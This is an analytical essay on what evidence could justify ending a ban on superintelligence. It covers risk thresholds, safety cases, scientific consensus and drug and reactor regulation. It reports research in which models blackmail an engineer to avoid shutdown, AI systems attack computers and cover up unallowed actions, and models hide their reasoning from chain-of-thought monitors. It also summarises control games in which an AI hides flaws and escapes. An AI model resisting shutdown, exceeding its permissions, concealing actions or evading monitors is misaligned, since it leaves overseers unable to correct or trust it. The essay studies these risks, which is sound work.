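- the AI does not make its own goals safe;
- nothing deters it.

GPT-4 passes easily because it could not have improved itself into a superintelligence, and the catastrophe requires every condition to be met. For a system that could improve itself that far, someone would have to estimate the probability of each remaining condition. Barrett and Baum left their probabilities blank because many of the values were too uncertain.

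Testing can't establish failure rates this low. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a system fails less than once in 100 million years, testers would need about 300 million years of operation without a failure. Running many copies at once wouldn't solve this, because the copies would share the same flaws. Russell himself testified that the risk is very difficult to estimate, partly because nobody understands how the systems work.

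*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) suggests using subjective probabilities where experts can't agree on a likelihood. That at least makes the uncertainty visible, but Koessler and colleagues warn that a threshold gives companies a reason to produce artificially low estimates. Subjective estimates are the easiest kind to lower. They recommend using risk thresholds mainly to help set capability thresholds, which are limits on what a model can do before its developer must add safeguards. Testers can measure capabilities more reliably than risk. Koessler and colleagues would still let risk estimates inform a decision but not determine it, whereas a conditional prohibition with a numerical test would need the estimates to determine it.

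### The Compton constant

Max Tegmark wants AI companies to calculate the probability that powerful AI will escape human control. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025), which he co-wrote, calls this probability the "Compton constant". Tegmark estimates it at 90 per cent, according to the Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025).

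Engels and colleagues tried to measure how well weaker AI systems can oversee stronger ones. They had language models play four games in which a "Guard" tries to stop a "Houdini". In one, Houdini hides a malicious flaw in a program and the Guard looks for it. In another, Houdini plays an AI trying to escape from a fictional company. They then estimated how a chain of overseers would perform, in which a trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which checks the next.

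"Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight" considers a Houdini rated 400 points above the first Guard on a general scale like the one for chess players. With that gap, the stronger side should win about ten games in eleven. Oversight would succeed 9 to 14 per cent of the time in three of the four games. In the fourth, a debate before a judge, it would succeed 52 per cent of the time, though a judge who guessed would be right half the time.

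Tegmark's 90 per cent is close to the failure rates in those three games, but the games are weak evidence about the real world. In the escape game, one language model played a prisoner, as instructed, and another decided whether it escaped. Engels and colleagues ask for more realistic games before anyone treats the results as an estimate of the real probability.

They also point out that the danger may recur. If each new round of oversight could fail permanently, the relevant measure is how long control lasts. With one round a year and a Compton constant of 10 per cent, people would have an even chance of losing control within seven years, while at Russell's one in 100 million it would take about 69 million years to reach the same odds.

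#### What the physicists calculated

The constant gets its name from the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller asked whether an atomic explosion might set off nuclear fusion in the nitrogen of the air and burn up the atmosphere. J. Robert Oppenheimer took the worry to his superior, Arthur Compton. Meanwhile Hans Bethe worked on the problem and found ignition "incredibly unlikely", he told Horgan in a 1991 interview (*Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*). A 1946 report by three Manhattan Project scientists, including Teller, explained that at any temperature the heated air would lose energy through radiation faster than fusion could supply it.

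The famous number appeared much later, in 1959, when the novelist Pearl Buck wrote that Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the Earth had been more than about three in a million, and that the calculated figure was slightly less. *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* (Yiu, 2020) reproduces the passage. Other writers have since changed the number. Horgan and the Guardian give one in three million, and Engels and colleagues give 3 × 10⁻⁵, or three in 100,000.

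Bethe said that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton, who had never seen the calculations. He also said that there had been no probability to calculate, because ignition was "simply impossible". Philip Ball, writing in Nautilus, wonders how much of the interview took place, since many of Buck's quotations repeat Compton's 1956 memoir almost word for word. So the threshold that the Compton constant is named after may well never have been applied.

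An argument about mechanism convinced the physicists. They made generous assumptions about how hot a bomb could get and showed that the reaction would still die out. The last sentence of the 1946 report, which Häggström quotes, still calls further work "highly desirable" because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis. Bethe (1946) described public concern about a chain reaction as "very well taken". But anyone who knew the physics could check the argument.

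AI researchers have no comparable theory of why a superintelligence would stay under control. Until they do, a company's Compton constant will mostly be its employees' judgement expressed as a percentage. Tegmark thinks that is still better than a company saying "we feel good about it", and that a figure agreed on by several companies would create the political will for global rules. He is probably right that publishing an estimate helps, since outsiders can then ask for the reasoning, so requiring companies to disclose one would be a good rule. But an estimate that rests mostly on judgement is a poor test for ending a ban.

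### Safety cases

Calls for developers to provide evidence of safety had left the details vague. In response, *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) set out how a developer could argue that an AI system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, with a probability below, for example, 0.1 per cent over the period of its use. The reasoning in a safety case matters as much as the probability. Six British industries already use safety cases.

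GPT-4 is one of their examples. OpenAI would begin by describing everything it was deploying: millions of running copies, the contractors who review suspicious outputs, and the rules for changing how people may use the system. It would then list the outcomes to rule out, such as a copy leaving the company's servers, and defend its assumptions about the setting, such as that thieves can't steal the weights. Next it would divide the system into parts, such as one copy together with the program that monitors it. It would argue that no part is likely to cause a catastrophe alone, and then that the parts are unlikely to cause one together.

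Clymer and colleagues describe four kinds of argument that could support these claims:

| Argument | Claim |
|---|---|
| Inability | The system couldn't cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting |
| Control | It couldn't cause one with the present safeguards around it |
| Trustworthiness | It could cause one, but it won't |
| Deference | Credible AI advisers judge it to be safe |

An inability argument would be enough to show that GPT-4 is safe. Testers think of ways the model could cause a catastrophe, design tasks it would have to master first, train it on those tasks, and show that it still fails. Häggström quotes a similar but vaguer conclusion from OpenAI's own report on GPT-4, that the model was "probably not yet capable of" copying itself and gathering resources, but that further research was needed.

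Developers couldn't plausibly claim that a superintelligence was too weak to do harm, so they would need one of the other arguments for its safety, and those are much less developed.

A control argument assumes that the system may be trying its best to cause a catastrophe, and shows that the safeguards would stop it. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), researchers now apply control techniques to AI agents as the agents run. In 2025, Korbak and colleagues published a structure for arguing that such techniques make a possibly misaligned system safe to deploy. But as of October 2026, nobody had demonstrated a safety case of that kind. The low success rates in Engels and colleagues' games suggest that such a case would be hardest to write for the systems that most need one.

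Developers who make a trustworthiness argument rely on the system's past behaviour, so they have to show that it will behave the same way later. Clymer and colleagues identify two problems. Testers may miss a rare input that makes the system behave disastrously, and the conditions of real use may differ from those of the tests. MIRI also worries that a system might behave well only until it has an opportunity to do otherwise. Häggström argues that this makes current testing circular, because the results are meaningful only if the model isn't deceiving the testers, which is part of what they are trying to find out. Developers could avoid this circularity if they could read a system's intentions directly from its weights, but Clymer and colleagues think that justifying arguments of this kind would probably take fundamental research advances.

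Before evaluators can defer to an AI adviser about whether a system is safe, they need a trustworthiness argument for the adviser. Deference could still be progress if the adviser were a weaker system that people understood better, but it would then have to judge a system more capable than itself.

Clymer and colleagues rated 16 safety arguments on practicality, strength, and whether they would still work for very powerful systems. None got full marks on all three, so although the format is ready to use for superintelligence, it still lacks adequate arguments.

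Safety cases also share the difficulties of risk thresholds. Clymer and colleagues give 0.1 per cent per deployment as an example of an acceptable risk, which is 100,000 times Russell's yearly limit. But their example covers catastrophes that may be as small as thousands of deaths, and they want lower limits for worse outcomes.

Developers write their own safety cases and want them to succeed, so they may leave out inconvenient evidence. Clymer and colleagues suggest that evaluators should also review a "risk case" that argues the opposite, as in a trial, and that auditors should be able to withdraw approval if new evidence undermines the argument. These are good ideas, but they depend on evaluators who understand the system well enough to notice what both sides have missed.

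### Scientific consensus

The Statement's signatories ask for agreement about the evidence without saying what the evidence should be. One advantage is that scientists could accept a kind of evidence that nobody has thought of yet. But the phrase "broad scientific consensus" leaves open who has to agree, how many of them, and on what.

The most important part of a consensus rule is the claim that scientists have to agree on. Most respondents to the 2023 survey of AI researchers put the chance of an "extremely bad" outcome below 10 per cent, so somebody could report majority agreement that the risk is low. But a risk just below 10 per cent would still be almost ten million times Russell's limit. Scientists can't agree that a system is safe enough until they know how safe it has to be, so a consensus rule needs at least a rough threshold.

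Experts don't currently agree on any figure. *The Economics of p(doom)* cites a 2025 study by Field that found experts split into two polarised camps, partly because some have had much more exposure than others to the main ideas in AI safety. The result of a vote would therefore depend on who could vote. Safety researchers know the arguments well, but many of them probably entered the field because they were already worried. Developers know their own systems best, but they also have the most money at stake.

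The question of atmospheric ignition shows both what a useful consensus might look like and what kind to avoid. A few physicists settled the matter among themselves in wartime, and the public had no say. According to Ball, their report remained classified until 1973. But the consensus held up when people outside the project raised the question again. In 1975 H. C. Dudley, a professor of radiation physics, warned in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that a nuclear explosion might ignite the air or the oceans. Bethe and others could answer with calculations, and Dudley's continued objections didn't make their answer less convincing.

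A consensus doesn't have to be unanimous, because requiring unanimity would give every dissenter a veto. It matters more that independent experts can check the replies to the dissenters. For superintelligence, a reasonable standard might require a large majority of AI researchers, including most of those who had previously thought the danger serious, to agree that a particular method keeps the risk from a particular system below a stated level. A change of mind among the previously worried researchers would be better evidence than the continued confidence of people who were never worried.

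GPT-4 would pass a test of scientific consensus today, since few researchers would now argue that it could escape human control. But much of that confidence comes from years of use, and before the release OpenAI concluded only that it "probably" could not. It is much harder to say whether scientists could reach a consensus on a superintelligence before it exists, and who would decide that they had.

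The standards could also be combined. Developers could write a safety case that aims at a numerical threshold and includes formal proofs about some components, and scientific agreement could determine whether the case succeeds. This would make the Statement's condition more definite, although a flaw in any part would weaken the whole.

| Standard | What developers must show | Main proposers | Result for GPT-4 | Main weakness |
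|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | The system meets a mathematical specification, given a world model | Dalrymple and colleagues; Tegmark and Omohundro | Fails, because nobody can specify harmless advice or verify the network | Nobody knows how to write the specification and world model for a general system |
| Risk threshold | The probability of a stated harm is below a fixed number | Stuart Russell; Max Tegmark, who asks for the calculation but names no limit | Probably passes, though OpenAI gave no figure | Nobody can estimate the risk reliably |
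| Safety case | A structured argument, with evidence, that catastrophe is unlikely | Clymer and colleagues; Aguirre | Could pass, because the model is too weak to cause a catastrophe | The arguments for stronger systems need research that nobody has yet done |
| Scientific consensus | Scientists broadly agree that superintelligence will be safe and controllable | The Statement's signatories | Passes now, after years of use | The Statement doesn't define the experts, the level of agreement or the acceptable risk |

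## Can safety be shown before the system exists?

GPT-4 has been used for years, but nobody could build up such a record for a superintelligence under a conditional prohibition, because developers would need evidence of its safety before they were allowed to build it. The lack of evidence also makes it harder to show that superintelligence is dangerous, as *AI Risk Skepticism* acknowledges. Yampolskiy writes there that nobody can test superintelligent systems for safety, since none exist, and he treats doubts about their danger as more reasonable than doubts about the risks of AI already in use.

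A government could make the dilemma less severe by letting a company finish the system and test it before release, as in Bostrom's models. But if people couldn't safely study the finished system, evidence of its safety would have to come from weaker systems or from an argument.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose a system fails with probability *p* each time someone uses it, and testers run *n* independent trials without seeing a failure. The chance of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)^*n*. By the usual convention, testers can rule out any value of *p* that would have made the clean record less than 5 per cent likely, so they solve

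(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

If a system completes a large number of trials, *n*, without a failure, testers can say with 95 per cent confidence that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. After 300 such trials, the bound is 1 per cent. Lowering it to one in a million takes about three million trials without a failure.

The space shuttle's 24 successful flights before *Challenger* broke apart in 1986 could not rule out a failure rate of 11 per cent. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares warnings about AI with those that engineers gave NASA before the accident, and points out that neither group had large statistical trials to draw on. People who manage risks often have to use imprecise and contested expert estimates, because doing nothing is also a choice. This is a good reason to act on a rough estimate that the danger is large, but it is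 much less help to a developer who has to show that the danger is tiny.

Deciding what counts as a trial is also hard. Testers can learn a lot about how a model converses from a million conversations with it. But if they want to know whether a training method produces systems that stay under control even when they could escape, each trial is one trained system with a real chance to escape. Before anybody builds a superintelligence there have been no such trials, so the formula gives no bound. After one success the bound would be 95 per cent. If a failure killed everyone, nobody would be left to record it, so the record would show no such failures however high the risk was.

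### How often is a safety argument wrong?

The Manhattan Project's physicists didn't need a million test explosions to conclude that the atmosphere wouldn't catch fire, because they had an argument. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain why even a good argument can't support a very low probability on its own. An expert who calculates a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophe has calculated the chance *if the argument is sound*. To get the actual chance, one has to include the possibility that it isn't:

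P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe if sound) × P(sound) + P(catastrophe if flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose a developer claims a risk of one in a billion, but there is a one-in-1,000 chance that the argument has a serious flaw, in which case the risk is 10 per cent. The possibility of a flaw then contributes a risk of 0.1 × 0.001, or one in 10,000. That is 100,000 times the developer's figure, and refining the original calculation would hardly change it.

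Ord and colleagues use a gentler example, in which the risk is only one in 1,000 even if the argument is flawed, and get a total of just over one in a million. The result depends heavily on what would happen if the argument failed:

| Chance that the argument is flawed | Risk if flawed is 0.1% | Risk if flawed is 10% | Risk if flawed is 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,100 |
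| 1 in 10 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 11 |

MIRI's researchers would choose the right-hand column, because they expect disaster unless somebody has solved alignment. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor would presumably choose a column nearer the left, if they agreed to use a number at all, because they expect other safeguards to hold. So people could agree on how reliable a safety argument is and still disagree about the risk by a factor of 900.

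A flaw rate of one in 1,000 is optimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers if every paper received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. A separate check found errors in about 11 per cent of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*. Most were rounding or copying mistakes, and many may have been harmless. But the control of superintelligence is a much younger subject than medicine, so researchers have had less time to learn which kinds of argument fail.

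An argument can go wrong in its theory, its model or its calculations. To predict whether an asteroid will hit the Earth, astronomers need a theory of gravity, a model of where the asteroid and the planets are, and correct arithmetic. The chance that the whole argument is sound is the chance that all three are good enough:

P(sound) = P(theory) × P(model, given the theory) × P(calculations)

If a developer is 90 per cent sure of a safety argument's theory, 90 per cent sure of its model and 99 per cent sure of its calculations, the argument has about an 80 per cent chance of being sound. A computer-checked proof that eliminated calculation errors would raise that to 81 per cent. AI's recent success with such proofs therefore does little to strengthen a safety argument whose main weaknesses are its theory and model.

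One objection is that extra uncertainty could just as well mean the risk is lower than the expert thinks. Ord and colleagues agree that this is possible in general, but a claim of one in a billion leaves almost no room for the risk to be lower. Another objection is that the task becomes hopeless, because every argument might be flawed. Ord and colleagues reply that a second, independent argument helps a great deal. If each argument has a one-in-1,000 chance of a flaw, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. If the risk is 10 per cent when both are flawed, the total is one in ten million, which is still ten times Stuart Russell's proposed yearly limit. Independence would also be hard to achieve, since two arguments about the same network would probably share assumptions about how training shapes its goals.

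*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) applies the point to the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva that some people feared might destroy the Earth. It concludes that most of the possible risk lay in the chance that the safety assessment was flawed. The laboratory ran the collider anyway, without disaster. Physicists had a second reason for confidence, because cosmic rays had been striking the Earth at higher energies for billions of years. Disaster was therefore unlikely even if the main calculation was wrong. There is no comparable natural evidence about the safety of superintelligence.

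If the risk after a failed argument is 10 per cent, developers can meet a limit of one in 100 million only with an argument that has less than a one-in-ten-million chance of a serious flaw. Probably nobody could write such an argument on a new subject, so a government that took Russell's figure literally might never lift the ban. An ordinary argument could meet a limit of 1 per cent, because a one-in-ten chance of being wrong would be just low enough. Developers can also reduce the 10 per cent risk by adding safeguards that would limit the damage if the main argument failed.

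### Is control impossible in principle?

Yampolskiy thinks no safety argument for a superintelligence could succeed. In the *Nautilus* essay, he and Tam Hunt argue that controlling such a system requires explaining its choices, predicting them, and verifying both the explanations and the predictions. Nobody can explain why today's systems make particular decisions, and nobody could predict a superintelligence's specific actions, even knowing its goals, without being equally intelligent. People who can't explain or predict a system's behaviour can't verify their conclusions about it.

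Hunt and Yampolskiy also argue that operators couldn't fall back on unplugging a superintelligence, because it would exist in many copies and would have anticipated every attempt. They say operators couldn't rely on having programmed it to be kind either, since it might rewrite itself or persuade people to rewrite it.

Their claim about prediction is true, but it proves less than they need. An ordinary chess player can't predict Stockfish's next move, or she would play as well as Stockfish. She can still predict that it will win, and that it will never move a rook diagonally, because its programmers built in the rules of chess. To control a system, people need general predictions like these, for example that it will stop when they tell it to. They don't need to know which theorem it will prove or which drug it will design.

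Companies train their AI systems instead of writing them, so nobody can put "stop when told" into a network the way programmers put the rules of chess into Stockfish. This is a serious obstacle, but it comes from how companies build AI now, so it is weak evidence that every possible superintelligence would be uncontrollable.

Yampolskiy's claim about explanation has held up better. Smith reports in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that during 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside networks, gave up its ambitious attempt to reverse-engineer models and turned to more practical problems. Lindsey (2026) describes a similar change at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*. The team there used to aim mainly to understand fully how networks work, but now concentrates on research that should help with safety within about 18 months.

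Both teams still think partial explanations are worth having. An overseer who could reliably tell whether a system was lying about one important thing might not need to know everything the system was computing. Nobody can reliably detect such lies yet, but doing so is a much smaller task than explaining the whole network.

#### What undecidability does and does not prove

Hunt and Yampolskiy begin by dividing problems into solvable, partially solvable, unsolvable and undecidable ones. A question is undecidable if no single procedure can answer it correctly in every case. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that whether a program will ever stop running is undecidable, and in 1953 Henry Rice extended the result to nearly every question about what programs compute. Whether a program will ever do harm seems to be undecidable too.

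Suppose a Checker could correctly label every program as safe or dangerous. A programmer could then write a program that runs the Checker on itself, does harm if the label is "safe", and stops without doing harm if the label is "dangerous". Either label would be wrong, so no such Checker can exist.

But the theorem is about all programs at once. People can still verify particular ones, as they did with the seL4 operating-system core, and designers can choose to write programs that are easy to verify.

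A presumption of danger also makes the task easier than the one Turing and Rice showed to be impossible, because the Checker can refuse to approve a program without classifying it as dangerous. If it refuses the mischievous program, the program stops and does no harm. The Checker has then rejected a harmless program, which is an acceptable mistake under the presumption of danger. A regulator needs a method that never approves a dangerous system, and undecidability doesn't rule one out.

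Undecidability still makes guarantees about trained networks harder to get. Nobody chose their structure to make proofs easy, so a checker that approves only what it can prove safe might reject all of them, including the safe ones. If a system designed its own successors, somebody would have to check each one, and would sometimes block a harmless improvement for lack of a proof. Regulators might accept that, but they would also need an exact definition of harm, which nobody has.

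Yampolskiy hasn't shown that control is impossible for systems designed to be controllable. If he had, the only sensible ban would be permanent. But this gap in his argument does little to help developers, because a conditional ban would still require them to produce a working method of control.

### Learning from weaker systems

Most researchers who think safety can be shown expect to learn how from models too weak to do much harm. In *Giving AIs safe motivations*, the philosopher Carlsmith (2025) calls situations where an AI could successfully go rogue "dangerous inputs". His plan starts with situations where it couldn't succeed, so people can safely watch whether it follows instructions. They then have to make sure that the good behaviour carries over to the dangerous situations, where a failure would be too dangerous to allow.

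Good behaviour from current models doesn't settle whether future models will behave well. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, writing as evhub (2025), considers most current language models "pretty well aligned". If he had to choose between the values that Claude 3 Opus and a median human would reach on full reflection, he would probably choose Claude's. But he is very worried about future models.

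Companies could try to close the gap in small steps. Before training each new model, researchers would predict how it would behave in safety tests, and they would train the next one only if the predictions were correct. Fewer things would change at each step, which partly answers the worry that a system able to take over would differ from its predecessors in too many ways. But twenty correct predictions in a row could not rule out a 13 per cent chance of error at the next step, and even that bound assumes that the next step resembles the previous ones.

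A theory of why a safety method works could justify more confidence than a series of successes. With such a theory, researchers could identify the conditions under which the method would fail and check whether a more capable system would meet them. The physicists who studied atmospheric ignition could do this because they knew how quickly heated air loses energy. AI researchers would need comparable knowledge of how training produces goals.

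The legal cap determines how many steps anyone can take. Under Scher and colleagues' low cap, researchers would have to learn mostly from the models they already had. Anthony Aguirre's higher cap would allow more experiments, and so more evidence, but companies could also come closer to a dangerous system without knowing it.

#### Answers that may come too late

Geoffrey Irving was chief scientist at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the government body that tests advanced models, and now holds the same post at Resolution, a new research organisation. In an interview for the *80,000 Hours Podcast*, recorded in June 2026, Irving said the companies' alignment plans might work, but he thinks nobody has compelling evidence that they will keep working as systems go from human-level to superhuman.

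He expects an abrupt change when models pass the human level. Until then, people can usually tell whether a model's work is good and correct its mistakes. After that, models will increasingly provide the feedback that companies use to train the next models. An increase in computing power that takes models past the human level could therefore be much riskier than an earlier increase of the same size, because people could no longer check the results themselves.

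In October 2026, Irving put the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50 per cent in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*. He uses the figure as a rough expression of how many basic disputes about the future of AI remain open, and he doesn't expect people to settle them until it is too late to change course. He thinks the next two to ten years will decide the outcome, so he wants AI development to pause now.

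Irving's argument strongly supports putting the burden of proof on developers. If clear evidence of danger would arrive only after the point of no return, a government that waits for it in effect lets the companies go ahead. But the argument also creates a problem for anyone who wants the ban to end. If a dispute can be settled only by building a superintelligence, it will stay open however long a pause lasts.

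Researchers can already measure some of what is in dispute, such as how far the effects of safety training spread and how much of a model's reasoning its overseers can see. They can't directly observe what a system would do with a real opportunity to take power until a system has one. A pause will help most if research on the questions they can study now also answers that one.

#### Could AI do the safety research?

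Some also hope that AI will speed up the search for evidence. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, built automated researchers from one of Anthropic's Claude models and gave them ten known failures to reduce, including deception and telling users what they want to hear. These searched the literature, proposed training methods and tested them. Their best methods beat those of 28 experienced human researchers, who had up to eight hours each. The methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger than the ones they were designed for. Starting from the humans' ideas didn't improve the automated researchers' results.

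This is an impressive result on problems where success is easy to measure. Chen and colleagues chose failures that already had public tests, so they could use a score to tell whether a fix had worked. They note that other tasks, such as finding out what a model knows but doesn't disclose, have no such score. An automated researcher could be dangerous on those tasks, they say, because people might not notice its mistakes. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), a summary of the same study, calls measuring the success of alignment research "enormously challenging".

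Gathering evidence that a superintelligence will be safe is mostly the harder kind of task. AI could still shorten a pause considerably by doing the measurable work and freeing human researchers for the rest.

### The evidence by December 2026

The most encouraging results of 2026 came from training that also affected behaviour in situations it did not cover. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied fictional dilemmas in which an AI could, for example, blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in an average of 22 per cent of runs across three such tests. The researchers tried several kinds of extra training.

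| Extra training for Claude Sonnet 4 | Misbehaviour afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 10,000 examples of an AI resisting similar temptations | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the AI also reasons about its ethics and values | About 3% |
| Nearly three times as much of this material | About 1% |

The researchers then used examples in which a *user* faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives advice. Although these conversations look quite different from the tests, in which the AI itself has to act, they produced the same improvement with about 1/28 as much text. The resulting model also did better in a broader audit of its behaviour.

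In another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave) and on stories about well-behaved AIs. The rate of blackmail fell from 65 to 19 per cent. In further experiments, the benefits of training on such documents lasted through the later stage in which a company rewards a model for good answers. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that two models could go through identical alignment training and still end up with different values, depending on which documents the researchers had trained them on first.

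The argument for learning from weaker systems depends on good behaviour carrying over from one kind of situation to another, and here it did. But the new situations were still fictional tests on existing models, and none gave an AI a real chance to take over.

The study also gives a reason not to accept test scores as proof of safety. Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 directly on situations resembling the blackmail test, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in situations very different from those, it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it removes little of the misalignment and makes the rest harder to detect. A regulator would therefore need tests that the developer had never seen.

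Claude Opus 4.5 scored zero on these tests of misbehaviour, but Kutasov and colleagues don't claim this guarantees safety, because they can't rule out situations in which it would choose to take catastrophic action on its own. They worked mainly with small and medium-sized models and don't know whether their methods will keep working on more capable ones. They describe the alignment of superintelligent AI as "still an unsolved problem".

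Seven months later, Lindsey was less encouraging about the same family of models, writing that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. He also reported that Claude and other AI systems had attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take.

The two accounts are compatible. Kutasov and colleagues showed that some carefully chosen training spreads well, while Lindsey was describing what often happens. Lindsey's observation matters more for a developer who has to show that a superintelligence *will* be safe, because one good method doesn't help much if nobody can tell in advance which methods will carry over.

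If training can't guarantee good behaviour, overseers have to catch bad behaviour when it happens. One of their best tools has been the chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that models were poor at controlling this text, which made it a useful guide to what they were doing.

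The reassurance didn't last long. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, another OpenAI study from that November, Pachocki (2026) expected models to become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they become more intelligent. Pachocki acknowledges that the measures behind this forecast are imperfect, but Lindsey shares the concern and reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

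In May, UK AISI published *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, which drew on interviews with 25 experts to describe how people might lose the ability to audit models, monitor them and investigate incidents. In December, after testing new models before their release, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make monitoring possible were weakening, some faster than the institute had anticipated, and stated that alignment is not solved.

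A developer who wrote a safety case in March 2026 that relied on models' inability to control their written reasoning would have had to reconsider it by November, even if everything in it was true when written. A safety case for a superintelligence based on today's models could become outdated in the same way, and the jump in ability would be much larger. Lindsey's team hopes to make up for the loss by inspecting models' internal activity directly, but developers would first have to show that this method works and will keep working in systems more capable than those they tested.

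## Who would judge the evidence, and how do other fields do it?

If a safety case can go out of date within months, someone has to be responsible for checking whether it still holds. Other fields have had to decide who examines a developer's evidence and what happens when that evidence is inconclusive.

| | Who submits the evidence | Who judges it | If the evidence is inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|
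| US medicines | The drug company | The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | The FDA must refuse approval |
| US nuclear reactors | The company seeking a licence | The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) | The applicant loses |
| EU chemicals | The manufacturer or importer | Mostly the company itself, though an EU agency checks a sample | Sales can usually go ahead |

### Medicines

American drug law at first put the burden of proof on the government. Under the 1906 act, officials had to show that a medicine's label was false and misleading before they could take it off the market (Meadows, 2006, *Promoting Safe & Effective Drugs for 100 Years*). From 1912 they also had to prove that a seller who made false claims meant to defraud people. When a former shirt salesman sold an extract of horsetail weed as a diabetes remedy, the government took him to court and produced the death certificates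 of diabetics who had used it, but the jury found in his favor.

Congress first required manufacturers to show that their drugs were safe in 1938, after a poisonous ingredient in one medicine killed 107 people. But a company could still start selling a drug if the FDA failed to act within 60 days. Congress didn't require explicit approval, or proof that a drug works, until 1962, after doctors had linked the sleeping pill thalidomide to birth defects in thousands of babies in Western Europe. A law on superintelligence would also need a rule for missed deadlines, because a regulator will probably miss some when it barely understands the system it is reviewing.

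The U.S. Code's *Title 21—Food and Drugs* now requires the FDA to reject a drug if tests show that it is unsafe, but also if they "do not show that such drug is safe" or if the agency has too little information to tell. This is very close to the presumption of danger that the Statement's signatories want.

The statute also lets a company and the agency agree on the design and size of a trial beforehand. Once testing begins, the agency can change the agreement only if the company consents in writing or the agency finds a substantial scientific problem. This rule would be worth copying for AI. A developer couldn't choose its tests after seeing the results, and a regulator couldn't keep raising the standard of proof. Repeatedly raising that standard is one way a temporary ban might become the permanent one that Nick Bostrom fears.

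Drug law is lenient about development, the stage where the Statement's signatories are strictest. A chemist needs no approval from the FDA to make a new molecule, and a company may start testing it on people 30 days after submitting its plans unless the agency orders a halt. The company doesn't have to prove the drug is safe until it wants to sell it. This works because a drug that goes wrong in a trial harms people who agreed to take part, and because the FDA can withdraw a drug later, as it sometimes must. If none of the 3,000 patients in a trial suffers a particular side effect, the 3/*n* formula shows only that the rate is probably below one in 1,000, so doctors discover rarer harms after approval. A regulator might have no chance to withdraw a superintelligence that escaped control.

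A regulator can also lower the standard of proof without shifting the burden. The FDA used to ask for two main trials of a drug's effectiveness. In February 2026 its commissioner, Marty Makary, and a senior colleague, Vinay Prasad, announced that one would usually be enough. If an ineffective drug has a one-in-40 chance of passing one trial by luck, it has a one-in-1,600 chance of passing two. Makary and Prasad argued, according to BioPharma Dive (2026), that there are now other powerful ways to gain confidence in a drug. More than half of the 49 new medicines of 2020 had already reached the market after a single main trial.

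They may be right about drugs. But in *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* (Al-Faruque, 2026), former senior FDA officials said they were concerned about how the agency had developed and announced the policy. The agency published the change in a medical journal months before it issued the draft guidance, which the law firm Arnold & Porter analyses in *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026). If a law required AI developers to show that their systems were safe but let officials set the standard, new officials could lower it just as quickly.

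### Reactors

In American nuclear licensing, the applicant has the burden of proof unless the presiding officer orders otherwise (NRC, *§ 2.325 Burden of proof*). The applicant must show "reasonable assurance of adequate protection" (quoted in Nuclear Innovation Alliance, 2024) but doesn't have to prove that an accident is impossible.

In October 2026 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) finalised a rule that lets companies support an application for a commercial reactor with test results from government demonstration reactors. According to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026), they must still identify differences in design, site or hazards that could affect safety. An AI developer who used evidence from a weaker model to argue that a stronger one is safe would have to do the same. Nuclear engineers understand reactors well enough that they can usually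 tell which differences matter, whereas AI researchers could list the differences between two models but would often be guessing about which ones affect control.

Nuclear licensing also gives opponents more of a say than drug approval does. The drug statute lets a company appeal a decision against it, whereas opponents of a reactor can get a hearing on a specific objection before the NRC decides. The nuclear arrangement suits superintelligence better, since a wrongful approval would harm everyone. Congress also set up an independent committee of reactor experts to advise the NRC.

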